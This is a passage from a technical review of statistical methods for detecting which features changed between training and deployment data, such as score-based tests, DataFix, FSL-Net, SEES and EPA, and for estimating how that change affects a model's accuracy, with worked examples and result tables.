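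For each feature xⱼ, the method uses a source sample and a target sample to measure the distance between the two distributions of xⱼ conditional on the other features, averaged over values of those features. One option is to find the rows in each sample whose other features are closest to a given point, then compare their values of xⱼ with the KS statistic. With many features, even the closest rows may be far from that point.

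Kulinski and colleagues prefer to fit a density model to each sample and compare the models' scores. The score is the gradient of the log density with respect to the inputs. Since log p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) equals log p(x) − log p(x₋ⱼ), and the last term doesn't involve xⱼ,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log p(x_j\mid x_{-j})=\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log p(x)$$

A single gradient of the joint model therefore contains the conditional scores of all the features. The test statistic for feature j is the mean squared difference between the two models' scores, over rows from both samples:

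$$\gamma_j=\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log\hat p(x)-\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log\hat q(x)\right)^2\right]$$

If both models are normal distributions with the same covariance, the difference in scores is the precision matrix times the difference in means. A feature whose mean shifted only because another feature's mean shifted then has a score difference of zero, as in Cai and colleagues' test.

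To set a threshold for each feature, the method pools the two samples, repeatedly draws new pairs of samples from the pool and recalculates the statistics. It raises an alarm if any feature's statistic exceeds its Bonferroni-corrected threshold. It then reports the k features with the largest statistics, where the user has to choose k.

Kulinski and colleagues simulated networks of 25 sensors. In half of the runs, they simulated an attack by replacing one sensor's readings with independent draws from that sensor's own distribution. They varied the mutual information between this sensor and the rest, which measures how well the others predict it. For normally distributed readings, mutual information of 0.2 (using natural logarithms) means the other sensors explain about 33 percent of this sensor's variance, and 0.01 means they explain about 2 percent. In the table, precision is the share of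 alarms that named the right sensor, and recall is the share of attacks that the method detected and traced to the right sensor.

| Mutual information | Score: precision / recall | KS with the same model | KS with nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.92 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 / 0.55 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.56 / 0.52 |
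| 0.01 | 0.61 / 0.13 | 0.58 / 0.10 | 0.48 / 0.36 |
| Seconds per test | 0.044 | 1.408 | 2.246 |

KS tests on single columns had a recall of zero at every level. The score method was more than 30 times faster than the KS test with the same model, because it needs only one gradient for all 25 sensors.

When three sensors were attacked in a network where every sensor was linked to every other and the mutual information was 0.2, the score method detected every attack but found only 78 percent of the attacked sensors, even though it was given the number to find. In randomly linked networks, it again detected every attack but found only half of the attacked sensors. The difference may arise because some sensors in a random network have few or no links. Replacing an isolated sensor's readings with draws from its own distribution does not change the joint distribution.

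Localisation also needs more data than detection. In a simulated stream from the fully linked network, the method detected every attack on three sensors with windows of 400 rows, but it identified only 52 percent of the attacked sensors. With 1,000 rows, it identified 76 percent.

The test can detect only changes that its density model can represent. Most of these experiments used a normal distribution, which is determined by its means and covariances, so the test would miss a change in the shape of a feature's distribution that left both the same.

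### Removing columns until the rest match

Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction*, define the problem differently. They look for the smallest set of features whose removal gives the remaining features the same joint distribution in source and target. Their method, DataFix, searches for this set with a classifier:

1. Train a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to tell source rows from target rows.
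2. Use its balanced accuracy on held-out rows to estimate the total variation distance between the two samples. The estimate is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so guessing gives 0 and perfect separation gives 1.
3. Rank the features by how much the forest relies on them, and remove those at the top. The larger the estimated distance, the more features DataFix removes at once, but it never removes one with below-average importance.
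4. Repeat with the remaining features until the distance is at most 0.02, half of the features are gone, or a round removes nothing.
5. Plot the distance against the number of features removed, find the point where the curve flattens, and restore any features removed after it.

Suppose the shop's table also has several columns unrelated to region or payment. The total variation distance between source and target is 0.30, and the best possible classifier guesses "target" for every northern customer, which gives a balanced accuracy of 65 percent. If DataFix removes region first, the distance falls only to 0.21, because the share of card payments still rose from 55 to 76 percent. The distance reaches zero only after DataFix removes payment too.

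Barrabés and colleagues tested DataFix on 12 datasets with between 8 and 198,473 features, including gas-sensor readings, handwritten digits, health records from the UK Biobank and dog DNA. They randomly split each dataset in half and corrupted 5, 10 or 25 percent of the columns in one half. They replaced values with random numbers, reversed them, added small amounts of noise, rounded them to 0 or 1, passed them through a neural network, or replaced them with predictions from similar rows. They also shuffled the values within the corrupted columns, using either a separate random order for each column or the same one for all. Using the same order preserves the relations among the corrupted columns but breaks their relations with the rest.

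They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Barrabés and colleagues report that DataFix scored highest overall, even when they gave Kulinski and colleagues' methods the number of corrupted columns. Standard feature-selection methods did well on corruptions that altered a column's own distribution but failed completely on both kinds of shuffling. DataFix scored highest at all three fractions of corrupted columns, while two of the feature-selection methods did worst when only a few columns were corrupted.

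An F1 score depends on the fraction of corrupted columns even if a method's error rates stay the same. Suppose a method finds every corrupted column in a table of 1,000 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Its F1 score is 0.99 with 250 corrupted columns and 0.91 with 50. With only one corrupted column, the method also flags about ten uncorrupted ones, and the score falls to 0.17. A high score on a benchmark that corrupts at least 5 percent of the columns therefore doesn't guarantee useful results when far fewer columns change.

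DataFix assumes that fewer than half of the columns are corrupted, and some cases can't be solved without this assumption. If half of the columns are shuffled using the same new row order, each half still looks normal by itself and only the relations between the halves are broken, so it is impossible to tell from the data which half was shuffled. Barrabés and colleagues designed DataFix for tables rather than images, sound or text, and say it is too slow for streaming data.

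### Replacing the corrupted values

DataFix can also replace the values in the columns it has flagged. It first tries three repairs: a prediction from similar rows, a linear regression on the other columns, and random draws from the source. It keeps the one that a new classifier separates least well from the source. If the remaining distance is below 0.1, it stops. Otherwise it takes up to half of the target rows, the ones least like source rows, and tries many replacement values in each. It keeps the values that the classifier rates as most likely to come from the source, then retrains the classifier and checks the distance again.

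Replacing corrupted values with good predictions for each row can still create a new shift. If a corrupted feature originally had a standard normal distribution and was independent of the others, the prediction with the lowest mean squared error is 0 in every row. A classifier could easily tell a column of zeros from the original. Random draws from the source would restore the distribution, but they would provide no information about the original value in any individual row.

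Barrabés and colleagues checked whether the repaired data were still useful by training models on them and testing the models on untouched source data. On Musk2, a dataset of molecules, models that used only the repaired columns had a balanced accuracy of 90.2 percent with DataFix's repair, compared with 95.1 percent with the original values and 87.1 percent with linear regression, the next best repair. Filling each column with its average gave 50 percent, the same as guessing. But when the models could also use the uncorrupted columns, filling with averages gave 96.1 percent, slightly better than DataFix's 95.7 percent. An elaborate repair may therefore add little if the other columns contain the same information.

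Making the target resemble the source is appropriate only if the shift is an error. In the shop, 80 percent of the customers really are northern. Correcting that share to 50 percent would produce a table that no longer describes the shop's actual customers.

### A network that needs no retraining

DataFix trains new forests for every pair of datasets, which takes hours on large tables. *Feature Shift Localization Network* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same definition of the shift set but trains a neural network, FSL-Net, to find it directly. FSL-Net takes the source and target tables and returns a probability of corruption for each column. It flags every column with a probability above 0.5, so the user doesn't have to supply the number of corrupted columns.

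FSL-Net first summarises each table, column by column. The summary contains statistics such as the mean, standard deviation and a histogram, as well as the outputs of two small networks that process each row and average the results over all rows. These networks can capture relations between columns. FSL-Net then takes the squared difference between the source and target summaries, scales it by the size of the source summary, and passes the result to another network that calculates the probabilities.

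Averaging over rows makes their order irrelevant. Column order could still matter because the networks combine values from neighbouring columns, so Barrabés and colleagues shuffled the columns during training. The widest window covers 75 columns, so if only the relation between two columns further apart than that changes, the change will not appear in either table's summary.

The researchers trained FSL-Net on data from 1,350 real and simulated datasets. In each training example, they corrupted up to 25 percent of the columns, using different kinds of corruption from those in the DataFix benchmark. Training the final network took seven days. On the DataFix benchmark, which contained none of the training datasets, FSL-Net had a mean F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.307 for a simple threshold on differences in the ordinary statistics.

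FSL-Net was about as accurate as DataFix overall and about 36 times faster on average. On the UK Biobank data, it took 2 minutes where DataFix took up to 13 hours, with both running on 12 processor cores. Barrabés and colleagues also compared the two on CIFAR-10 and COIL-100, two image collections in which each pixel value is a feature:

| Dataset | FSL-Net, F1 | DataFix, F1 | FSL-Net, mean time | DataFix, mean time | DataFix, longest time |
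|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.957 | 0.891 | 2 minutes | 18 minutes | 49 minutes |
| COIL-100 | 0.972 | 0.981 | 29 minutes | 2 hours 55 minutes | 9 hours 9 minutes |

FSL-Net did worse than DataFix on two subtle corruptions: small amounts of noise, and numerical values replaced with predictions from similar rows. DataFix did worse when the predicted values were categories. Barrabés and colleagues suggest that a probability threshold below 0.5 might help FSL-Net find small changes, though it would presumably also wrongly flag more features.

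### When the definitions disagree

The two definitions of a changed feature can identify different features even with unlimited data. The conditional definition, which Kulinski and colleagues use, includes every feature whose distribution given the other features has changed. The removal definition, which DataFix and FSL-Net use, includes the smallest set of features whose removal leaves the rest with the same distribution in training and deployment.

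| Change | Conditional definition | Removal definition |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of regions changes and payment follows | Region | Region and payment |
| The same, with region recorded as both a name and a code | None | Name, code and payment |
| Independent draws replace one of three correlated sensors | All three sensors | The replaced sensor |
| Independent draws replace one of two correlated sensors | Both sensors | Either sensor |

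The removal definition applies to the region example only if the table has other columns that the shift does not affect. If region and payment were the only columns, removing both would leave no columns to match between training and deployment. Both papers by Barrabés and colleagues exclude shifts in every feature.

If a dataset records region twice, as a code and as a name, the conditional test will not detect a change in region, however large. The code and the name determine each other in both the source and the target, so neither column's distribution given the other columns changes. Near-copies have a similar effect because each column nearly determines the other.

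When a sensor's readings are replaced, the conditional definition can also count working sensors as changed. Suppose three normally distributed sensors have pairwise correlations of 0.8, and independent draws replace the readings of one. The other two are now independent of the replaced sensor, so each one's distribution given the other sensors has changed too. The score statistic is still largest for the replaced sensor, at about 8.5, compared with about 2.4 for each of the others. Reporting only the largest statistic would identify the right sensor here, but reporting every significant one would also flag the two working sensors.

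With only two sensors, both statistics are about 4.9. Replacing either sensor gives the same target distribution, the product of the two marginals, so no method can identify the replaced sensor from the data. Kulinski and colleagues acknowledge that this case cannot be solved without prior knowledge. The 2023 definition excludes it by requiring more unchanged features than changed ones, while the 2025 definition allows either sensor as an answer. DataFix would remove whichever sensor happened to have slightly more than half of the importance.

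The removal definition suits a broken or compromised sensor because it identifies what to disconnect so that analysts can trust the rest. The conditional definition is more informative when a population has changed, because it can attribute the rise in card payments to the region. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of change occurred could apply both definitions and examine the features that only one of them identifies as changed.

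### What a flagged feature does not establish

A feature can be flagged without having caused the shift. Suppose the shop doesn't record region, but customers' payment methods and delivery times both depend on it. When the share of northern customers rises, the two columns change and both definitions flag them, even though customers in each region behave as before. Kulinski and colleagues explicitly assume that sensors do not influence one another. Finding which causal mechanism changed requires further assumptions about how the variables affect each other.

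Flagging a feature also doesn't show that the shift harmed a model. The conditional tests, DataFix and FSL-Net don't take the deployed model as an input, so for a given shift they flag the same features however the model uses them. In the shop example, the same change in the mix of regions made one model more accurate and another less accurate. SEES, a method by Chen and colleagues, addresses this by selecting the shifted features and estimating the model's performance together.

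The researchers who measured the F1 scores for DataFix and FSL-Net knew which features had changed because they had inserted the corruptions themselves. In a natural shift, the changed features aren't known in advance, and the shift can also hide the change an analyst is looking for. Kulinski and colleagues inserted simulated attacks into real records of household energy use, gas-sensor readings and COVID-19 deaths. These records drift over time, and a threshold set without accounting for the drift raised an alarm in every test, with or without an attack. When they set the threshold from earlier stretches of clean data, the score method detected only 9 percent of attacks on the energy data, 2 percent on the gas data and none on the COVID-19 data. After they shuffled the rows in time to remove the drift, it detected 96, 100 and 83 percent. A more flexible density model detected 63 percent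 of attacks on the unshuffled energy data but traced only 4 percent to the right column, about the rate expected from picking one of the 26 columns at random.

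## Estimating and explaining the change in accuracy without target labels

Tracing a shift to one feature doesn't show how many of the model's predictions are now wrong, because counting mistakes requires target labels. Until those arrive, an analyst can only estimate accuracy from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and the estimate depends on what the analyst assumes has stayed the same between source and target.

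Suppose a model predicts that patients are ill if they have a fever. In the source, 20 percent of patients are ill, and 80 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of healthy ones have a fever. The model's accuracy is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 88 percent. In the target, the share of patients with a fever rises from 24 to 52 percent.

Under label shift, 80 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of healthy patients still have a fever, so the new share of ill patients, π, satisfies 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.52. This gives π = 60 percent and an accuracy of 84 percent. Under covariate shift, patients with and without a fever are each as likely to be ill as before, so only 37 percent of patients are ill and the accuracy is 80 percent. Both explanations fit the unlabelled data perfectly. Tasche makes the general point that, under his paper's assumptions, data alone can't distinguish label shift from covariate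 shift.

Two standard estimators each make one of these assumptions. BBSE (black box shift estimation) assumes label shift and solves the equation for π using the classifier's confusion matrix, which shows how often the classifier predicts each class for examples of each true class. KLIEP (the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure) assumes covariate shift and estimates a density ratio from the features alone. Sparse joint shift allows the label and a few features to change together, so it covers cases that neither estimator can handle.

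### When sparsity determines the answer

Chen and colleagues call a sparse joint shift identifiable if only one joint distribution of features and labels matches the target's feature distribution and differs from the source by an m-sparse joint shift. The analyst doesn't know which features belong to the shift set, so no other set of m features can be allowed to produce a different joint distribution that meets both conditions.

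Their example of a sparse joint shift with two binary features, given earlier, is not identifiable. The first feature equals 1 for 70 percent of negatives and 10 percent of positives in the source, but for half of each class in the target.

A rival explanation leaves the first feature's distribution within each class alone and changes the second feature instead. Let the second feature equal 1 in 36 percent of target examples, and let one-third of the labels be positive whatever its value. The first feature then equals 1 in 2/3 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 50 percent of examples, again whatever the second feature's value. The two explanations predict exactly the same table of features. They disagree about the accuracy of a model that predicts a positive label whenever the first feature is 0:

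| | Source | Target, if the first feature shifted | Target, if the second feature shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature equals 1 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Second feature equals 1 | 40% | 36% | 36% |
| Positive labels | 50% | 60% | 33% |
| Accuracy of the model | 80% | 50% | 77% |

More unlabelled rows wouldn't help, but a third feature could. Suppose it equals 1 for 90 percent of positives and 20 percent of negatives, regardless of the other two features, and these rates don't change. Its value would be 1 for 62 percent of target examples if the first feature had shifted and for 43 percent if the second had. The analyst could then tell which feature had shifted without seeing any labels.

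Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues generalises this. Let S be the true shift set, S′ any rival set of at most m features, and x_T the values of the features in neither set. Each explanation has its own density ratio, w or w′, and both must reproduce the target's features. For fixed values of the features in S and S′, therefore,

$$\sum_y \big[w(x_S,y)-w'(x_{S'},y)\big]\;p(x_T,\,x_{S\cup S'},\,y)=0\quad\text{for every }x_T$$

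The theorem requires the functions p(x_T, x_{S∪S′}, y), one for each label, to be linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero only if every weight is zero. The two density ratios must then be equal, so the explanations are the same.

Among source examples that agree on every feature in S and S′, the remaining features must still distinguish the classes. With two classes, the remaining features only need to have a different distribution in each. With three, no class's distribution may be a mixture of the other two. If the distribution for class C were an equal mixture of those for A and B, replacing C examples in the target with equal numbers of A and B examples would leave the target's feature distribution unchanged.

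If more than half of the features may shift, S and S′ can together include every feature. No features are then left over, so each function becomes a single number. Two numbers are always linearly dependent, so the condition fails. It also fails at exactly half if the sets don't overlap, as in the example with two features. With ten features, the theorem can therefore cover shift sets of at most four.

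Tasche gives a version of the condition that is easier to check. It uses as many summaries of the features as there are classes, such as indicators of the class that a good classifier predicts. The averages of each summary within each class, taken over source examples with the same values in S and S′, form a square matrix. If this matrix is invertible, the target distribution is identifiable.

With two classes and the predicted probabilities as summaries, the determinant of the matrix is proportional to the variance of the predicted probability among examples that share the same values in S and S′. It is zero if those features already carry all the information about the label, so the shop's unlabelled data couldn't reveal a fall in the northern return rate when payment added no information about returns beyond what region provided. Strong predictors in a shift set therefore make the shift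 harder to estimate without labels, because the more they reveal about the label, the less the other features can add.

Tasche's summary of the two-class result requires only that the remaining features add information for some values of the shifted features, but the calculation in his proof requires this for every value. For example, if payment helps predict who returns in the north but not in the south, the southern return rate remains unknown.

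A condition that holds only narrowly helps little with finite data. With the third feature above, an error of one percentage point in its measured frequency changes the estimated share of positives by 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 points. If the feature equalled 1 for 52 percent of positives and 50 percent of negatives, the same error would change the estimate by 50 points.

### How SEES estimates the gap

SEES (shift estimation and explanation under sparse joint shift) is the method that Chen and colleagues built on this theory. It has three steps:

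1. Find a weight function w(x, y) that depends on the label and at most m features, such that the reweighted source has nearly the same feature distribution as the target.
2. Apply the weights to the model's results on labelled source examples and compare the weighted accuracy with the unweighted one.
3. Report the features that the weights depend on.

The first step solves

$$\min_{w}\;D\Big(q(x),\;\sum_y w(x,y)\,p(x,y)\Big)\quad\text{with } w \text{ depending on at most } m \text{ features}$$

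where D is a distance between distributions. The sum over y is necessary because the target has no labels to compare. The second step estimates the change in accuracy as

$$\hat\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat w_i-1)\,c_i$$

where cᵢ is 1 if the model classifies source example i correctly and 0 otherwise. If the model does badly on a heavily weighted group, the estimated accuracy falls.

The variant for continuous features, SEES-c, builds the weights from simple functions of the features, with separate coefficients for each label. It chooses the coefficients that maximise

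$$\mathbb E_q\Big[\log\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)\Big]-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lVert a_i\rVert$$

subject to the weights averaging 1 over the source, where aᵢ contains all the coefficients that involve feature i. The sum inside the logarithm is the density ratio that w implies for the features alone. Maximising its average logarithm minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the reweighted source. The second term penalises each feature as a group, which pushes all of an unneeded feature's coefficients towards zero together. (The printed formula adds this term instead of subtracting it, which would reward extra features, so the sign is presumably a misprint.)

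SEES-c uses the trained model's estimate of p(y | x), the source probability of each label given the features, so overconfident estimates would distort the weights. The optimisation problem is convex, so a solver won't get stuck in a poor local solution. SEES-c then reports the m features with the largest coefficients.

SEES-d handles discrete features, or continuous ones that the analyst has divided into bins. For every possible shift set S of size m, it allows a separate weight for each combination of the label and the values of the features in S, and fits these weights by least squares. It then selects the set with the smallest remaining mismatch.

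Comparing full feature distributions would be impossible with many features, because the number of combinations of feature values grows exponentially. SEES-d instead compares tables of 2m features, always including S, together with the model's predicted class. Tables of this size can include both the true set and a rival, and the predicted class stands in for the leftover feature that distinguishes the labels. The computation is manageable when m is small. With 23 features, there are 23 × 22 = 506 combinations of candidate set and table for m = 1, but about two million for m = 3.

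Chen and colleagues prove that with enough data, SEES-d selects the right features with high probability and its weights approach the true ones. The proof assumes that the shift is exactly m-sparse, that the weights have an upper bound, and that the model's predictions satisfy the independence condition. SEES-c has no such guarantee.

### The simulated COVID-19 variant

In the simulation described earlier, a new variant raises the rate of positive tests from 40 to 80 percent among old people and from 40 to 50 percent among young people. Source and target each contain 5,000 people from each age group. The true weights are ratios of these rates, such as 0.8/0.4 = 2 for an old person with a positive test. Under label shift, everyone with the same label gets the same weight. The overall positive rate rises from 40 to 65 percent, so the best weights under this constraint are 0.65/0.4 ≈ 1.63 for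 every positive test and 0.35/0.6 ≈ 0.58 for every negative one.

| Group | True weight | Best weight under label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Old, positive | 2.00 | 1.63 |
| Old, negative | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Young, positive | 1.25 | 1.63 |
| Young, negative | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Even the best label-only weights have a mean squared error of about 0.09. Chen and colleagues measured 0.144 for BBSE, so it must also have misjudged how common positive tests had become. SEES-d correctly picked out age as the shifted feature, and it came closest to the true accuracy gap between source and target:

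| Method | Mean squared error of the weights | Accuracy gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| True value | – | 15.5 |
| SEES-d | 0.002 | 16.7 |
| SEES-c | 0.003 | 18.4 |
| BBSE | 0.144 | 26.3 |
| KLIEP | 0.573 | 1.58 |

KLIEP barely detected the change because it assumes that the mix of patients changed but each patient's risk of infection stayed the same.

The small error of SEES-d in this run was partly luck. Chen and colleagues repeated the simulation 200 times with new random samples and report a variance of 0.0033 for its estimated gap. With accuracy measured as a fraction, that is a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for SEES-c and 1.7 for BBSE. SEES-d may be able to represent the true weights easily, but it also estimates each weight freely, which probably makes it less stable.

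A second test on the same dataset measures how well the methods work when the analyst doesn't know which kind of shift has occurred. The figures below are square roots of the reported squared errors, in percentage points. The domain classifier baseline learns to separate source from target rows and turns its predictions into weights.

| Method | Label shift | Covariate shift in age | Joint shift in age and label |
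|---|---|---|---|
| SEES-c | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| SEES-d | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| BBSE | 2.0 | 17.9 | 11.6 |
| KLIEP | 6.7 | 2.8 | 13.9 |
| Domain classifier | 5.4 | 1.0 | 15.8 |

Neither variant of SEES is clearly the best when a specialised method's assumption holds, but neither fails badly in any column. An analyst who is sure that the shift is covariate shift would do better with the domain classifier, but the error could exceed 15 points if the analyst is wrong.

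### More features and natural shifts

Chen and colleagues tested how sparsity affects the estimates using data on bank customers, COVID-19 tests and credit-card debt. They fixed the sample size at 10,000 and let the label shift together with zero, one, two or three features. Under pure label shift, with no shifted features, both variants of SEES did slightly worse than BBSE because they allowed for changes that hadn't occurred. As more features shifted, their errors often grew but stayed below those of BBSE and KLIEP. With binary features and two labels, each additional shifted feature doubles the number of weights to estimate, from 2 for label shift to 16 for three features, and leaves fewer rows for estimating each weight.

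The user of SEES-d also has to choose m. If m is too small, the true weights aren't among the candidates, and if it is too large, several explanations may fit. When three features in the COVID-19 data had shifted, the results differed little for any m from 2 to 5. Values further from 3 increased the error, though it stayed below that of BBSE.

These simulations satisfy the sparsity assumption by design. Chen and colleagues also used three census tasks with natural shifts: predicting employment in four parts of the United States, income in four states, and insurance coverage in Iowa in 2014, 2016 and 2018. They trained a gradient-boosted tree model on one place or year and estimated its accuracy on another. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated accuracy gap over all pairs, in percentage points.

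| Task | SEES-c | SEES-d | BBSE | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment (EMPLOY) | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income (INCOME) | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance (INSURANCE) | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

SEES-c has the lowest error in every row. SEES-d is slightly worse than BBSE on insurance, although Chen and colleagues write that SEES consistently outperforms both baselines. They report an error reduction of up to 66 percent, which compares SEES-c with KLIEP on insurance. SEES-c reduces error by 19 percent compared with BBSE, the better baseline on that task.

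SEES-c also had the lowest errors for a neural network, with 2.2 points on insurance compared with 10.8 for BBSE and 7.3 for KLIEP. For a decision tree, it was narrowly behind SEES-d on employment and ahead elsewhere. The tables don't include a baseline that assumes accuracy hasn't changed, so they don't show how much of the natural gap any method captured. The low errors also don't establish that the shifts were sparse, because a sparse approximation can give a useful estimate even if many features changed a little.

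### Tasche's objections to the two algorithms

The first step of SEES chooses the shift set by how well the reweighted source fits the target's features. Tasche objects that a better fit doesn't make one set more plausible than another. Ordinary covariate shift and factorizable joint shift can always fit the features exactly. A good fit therefore can't confirm that a sparse joint shift has occurred, although it is evidence against one if no small set fits well.

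He also finds a gap in how SEES-c uses fitted coefficients to choose a set of features. Because a sparse joint shift in one set is also a sparse joint shift in every larger set, he suggests keeping all but the feature with the smallest contribution. That choice is the least likely to leave out a feature that shifted, but it explains very little, since it would name 19 of the columns in a 20-column table. It also conflicts with identifiability if the analyst doesn't know which feature to omit, because two different sets of 19 columns together include all 20 and leave no other features to decide between them.

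His objection to SEES-d is that it measures each candidate set on tables that contain that set's features, so different candidates are measured on different tables. This does no harm if one set fits its tables exactly and the others don't, but real shifts are rarely exactly sparse. SEES-d may then choose a set because its tables are easier to match, and miss the set that best fits the full distribution. Tasche again suggests searching among the larger sets to reduce the computation.

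He also offers a simpler estimator, which applies the confusion-matrix calculation separately for each combination of values in S. Suppose that in both age groups, a classifier detects 80 percent of positive COVID-19 cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of negative ones. After the variant arrives, it flags 66 percent of old people and 45 percent of young people. The calculation then gives the correct positive rates, which are (0.66 − 0.1)/0.7 = 80 percent among the old and (0.45 − 0.1)/0.7 = 50 percent among the young.

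This works well if the analyst already knows that age is the shifted feature. It can't identify the shifted feature, because each age group supplies as many equations as unknowns, so any other candidate set whose equations have a valid solution would fit equally well. SEES-d therefore compares extra features, which can make a wrong set fit badly. Tasche didn't test any of his proposals experimentally, so it isn't clear how often the problems he identifies change the result in practice.

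### Newer estimators and harder tests

Teisseyre and Mielniczuk assume that the analyst knows the shift set instead of searching for it. Their Conditional Probability Shift Model estimates how the label's probability depends on those features in the target. It starts from the source model, then alternates between predicting label probabilities for every target row and refitting the dependence to those predictions. No round lowers the likelihood of the observed target features, but the process may not reach the best solution.

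Teisseyre and Mielniczuk compared their model with SEES on records of 33,166 intensive-care patients, after resampling the data so that a disease became more common only among older patients. They measured the balanced accuracy of the corrected classifier, which is 0.5 for guessing. For chronic lung disease with a source rate of 5 percent, rising to 55 percent among older patients, SEES scored 0.563 and their model 0.675. With a source rate of 20 percent, rising to 70 percent, SEES scored 0.784 and their model 0.743. SEES seems to perform worse when the source contains few positive cases from which to estimate the weights. They leave for future work how to test whether the label's dependence on the features has changed significantly, and how to choose those features from the data.

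Amoukou and colleagues avoid estimating the full density ratio. Their method, EPA, looks for the smallest change to the source, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that makes certain averages equal to those in the target. If Φ(x) lists the quantities to match, the weights have the form

$$\lambda_i=\frac{\exp(\xi\cdot\Phi(x_i))}{\sum_j\exp(\xi\cdot\Phi(x_j))}$$

with one coefficient in ξ for each quantity. In the shop, matching the share of northern customers gives weights in the ratio 1.6 to 0.4, the same as the density ratio.

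The choice of Φ matters because matching means alone can miss a shift that affects the model. A distribution split evenly between −1 and +1 has the same mean as one split evenly between −2 and +2, but only the second has values above a model's threshold of 1.5. EPA therefore divides each feature and the model's prediction into ten bins and matches the share of examples in every bin. To explain a shift, it repeats the matching for different subsets of features and picks the smallest subset whose fit is within 5 percent of the best.

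In one set of tests, Amoukou and colleagues split a dataset by a single feature, for example at its median. The source contained one side and a tenth of the other, and the target contained the rest. They also resampled the labels so that 20 percent were positive in the source and 50 percent in the target. Selecting rows only by one feature and the label produces a 1-sparse joint shift. The table shows the average error of each estimate, grouped by how much the model's true error rose. They measured the model's error as the average difference between its predicted probability and the label, multiplied here by 100.

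| True rise in error | EPA | SEES-c | SEES-d | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 15 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| 15 to 21 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| 21 to 27 | 3.4 | 12.7 | 14.1 | 20.3 |
| 27 to 34 | 6.4 | 22.2 | 23.5 | 24.9 |

In the most harmful shifts, SEES was off by most of the change it was estimating, even though the shifts satisfied its main assumption. One likely reason is that these shifts require large weights. With a split at the median, only about 9 percent of the source comes from the side that makes up the whole target, so those rows need a weight of about 11 before any adjustment for the labels, compared with a maximum of 2 in the COVID-19 simulation. SEES-c may also have used weights that vary linearly with each continuous feature, as in the original experiments, and these can't represent a jump at the median.

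EPA's success is harder to explain. The weights in its main formula depend only on the features and the prediction, so they preserve the source's probability of the label given the features, which changes under joint shift. Amoukou and colleagues' theory bounds the error only if some single model works well in both source and target, and resampling the labels this strongly makes that assumption less plausible. Since they also designed EPA, an independent comparison would be valuable.

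EPA and SEES-c were closer on localisation. In joint shifts where the error rose by 15 to 21 points, EPA identified the responsible feature 86 percent of the time and SEES-c 83 percent, but SEES-d only 23 percent. The average run took about 5 seconds for EPA, 17 for SEES-d and 448 for SEES-c.

On census data from different states and years, where the shifts were not constructed to be sparse, EPA was again more accurate. When the model's error rose by 24 to 34 points, EPA's estimate was off by 5.5 points on average, compared with 16.3 for SEES-d and 18.6 for SEES-c. Amoukou and colleagues also report how often each method correctly warned of a harmful shift, but every joint and natural shift in the tests was harmful, so a method that always raised an alarm would have scored perfectly. The covariate shifts included harmless ones. In those tests, SEES-d detected 79 percent of the harmful shifts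 and raised false alarms on 18 percent of the harmless ones, while EPA detected 77 percent and raised false alarms on 6 percent.

### Dividing the change among its causes

SEES and EPA identify the features behind a shift but don't divide the change in accuracy among them. If some target labels are available, the analyst can measure the change directly and then ask how much of it each altered distribution accounts for.

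Take the shop model that errs on 20 percent of northern customers and 5 percent of southern ones. This time, as the northern share rises from 50 to 80 percent, northern customers also start to behave differently, which raises the model's error among them to 30 percent. The overall error doubles, from 12.5 to 25 percent. The mix of regions and the behaviour of northerners both contributed, but the size of each contribution depends on which change comes first:

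| Order | Due to the mix of regions | Due to northern behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mix changes first | 4.5 points | 8 points |
| Behaviour changes first | 7.5 points | 5 points |
| Average | 6 points | 6.5 points |

The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors. They always add up to the total change, here 12.5 points, and don't depend on an arbitrary order. Calculating them requires the error for every combination of changed and unchanged parts, and the number of combinations grows quickly, from 4 with two parts to 1,024 with ten.

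The analyst can estimate the combinations by reweighting. Reweighting the source by region gives the error after a change in the mix alone, 17 percent, without target labels. Estimating the error after a change in behaviour alone requires target labels, because the analyst must reweight labelled target customers to the old mix. If source and target share only some regions, this comparison is possible only for those regions. For a region that appears only in the target, the analyst can't separate the effects of mix and behaviour on the error, because nobody knows how its customers would have behaved before.

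The two parts need different fixes. If the change in customer mix accounts for most of the drop in accuracy, giving northern customers more weight in training may help. If their behaviour has changed, old labels from the north are misleading and the shop needs new ones.

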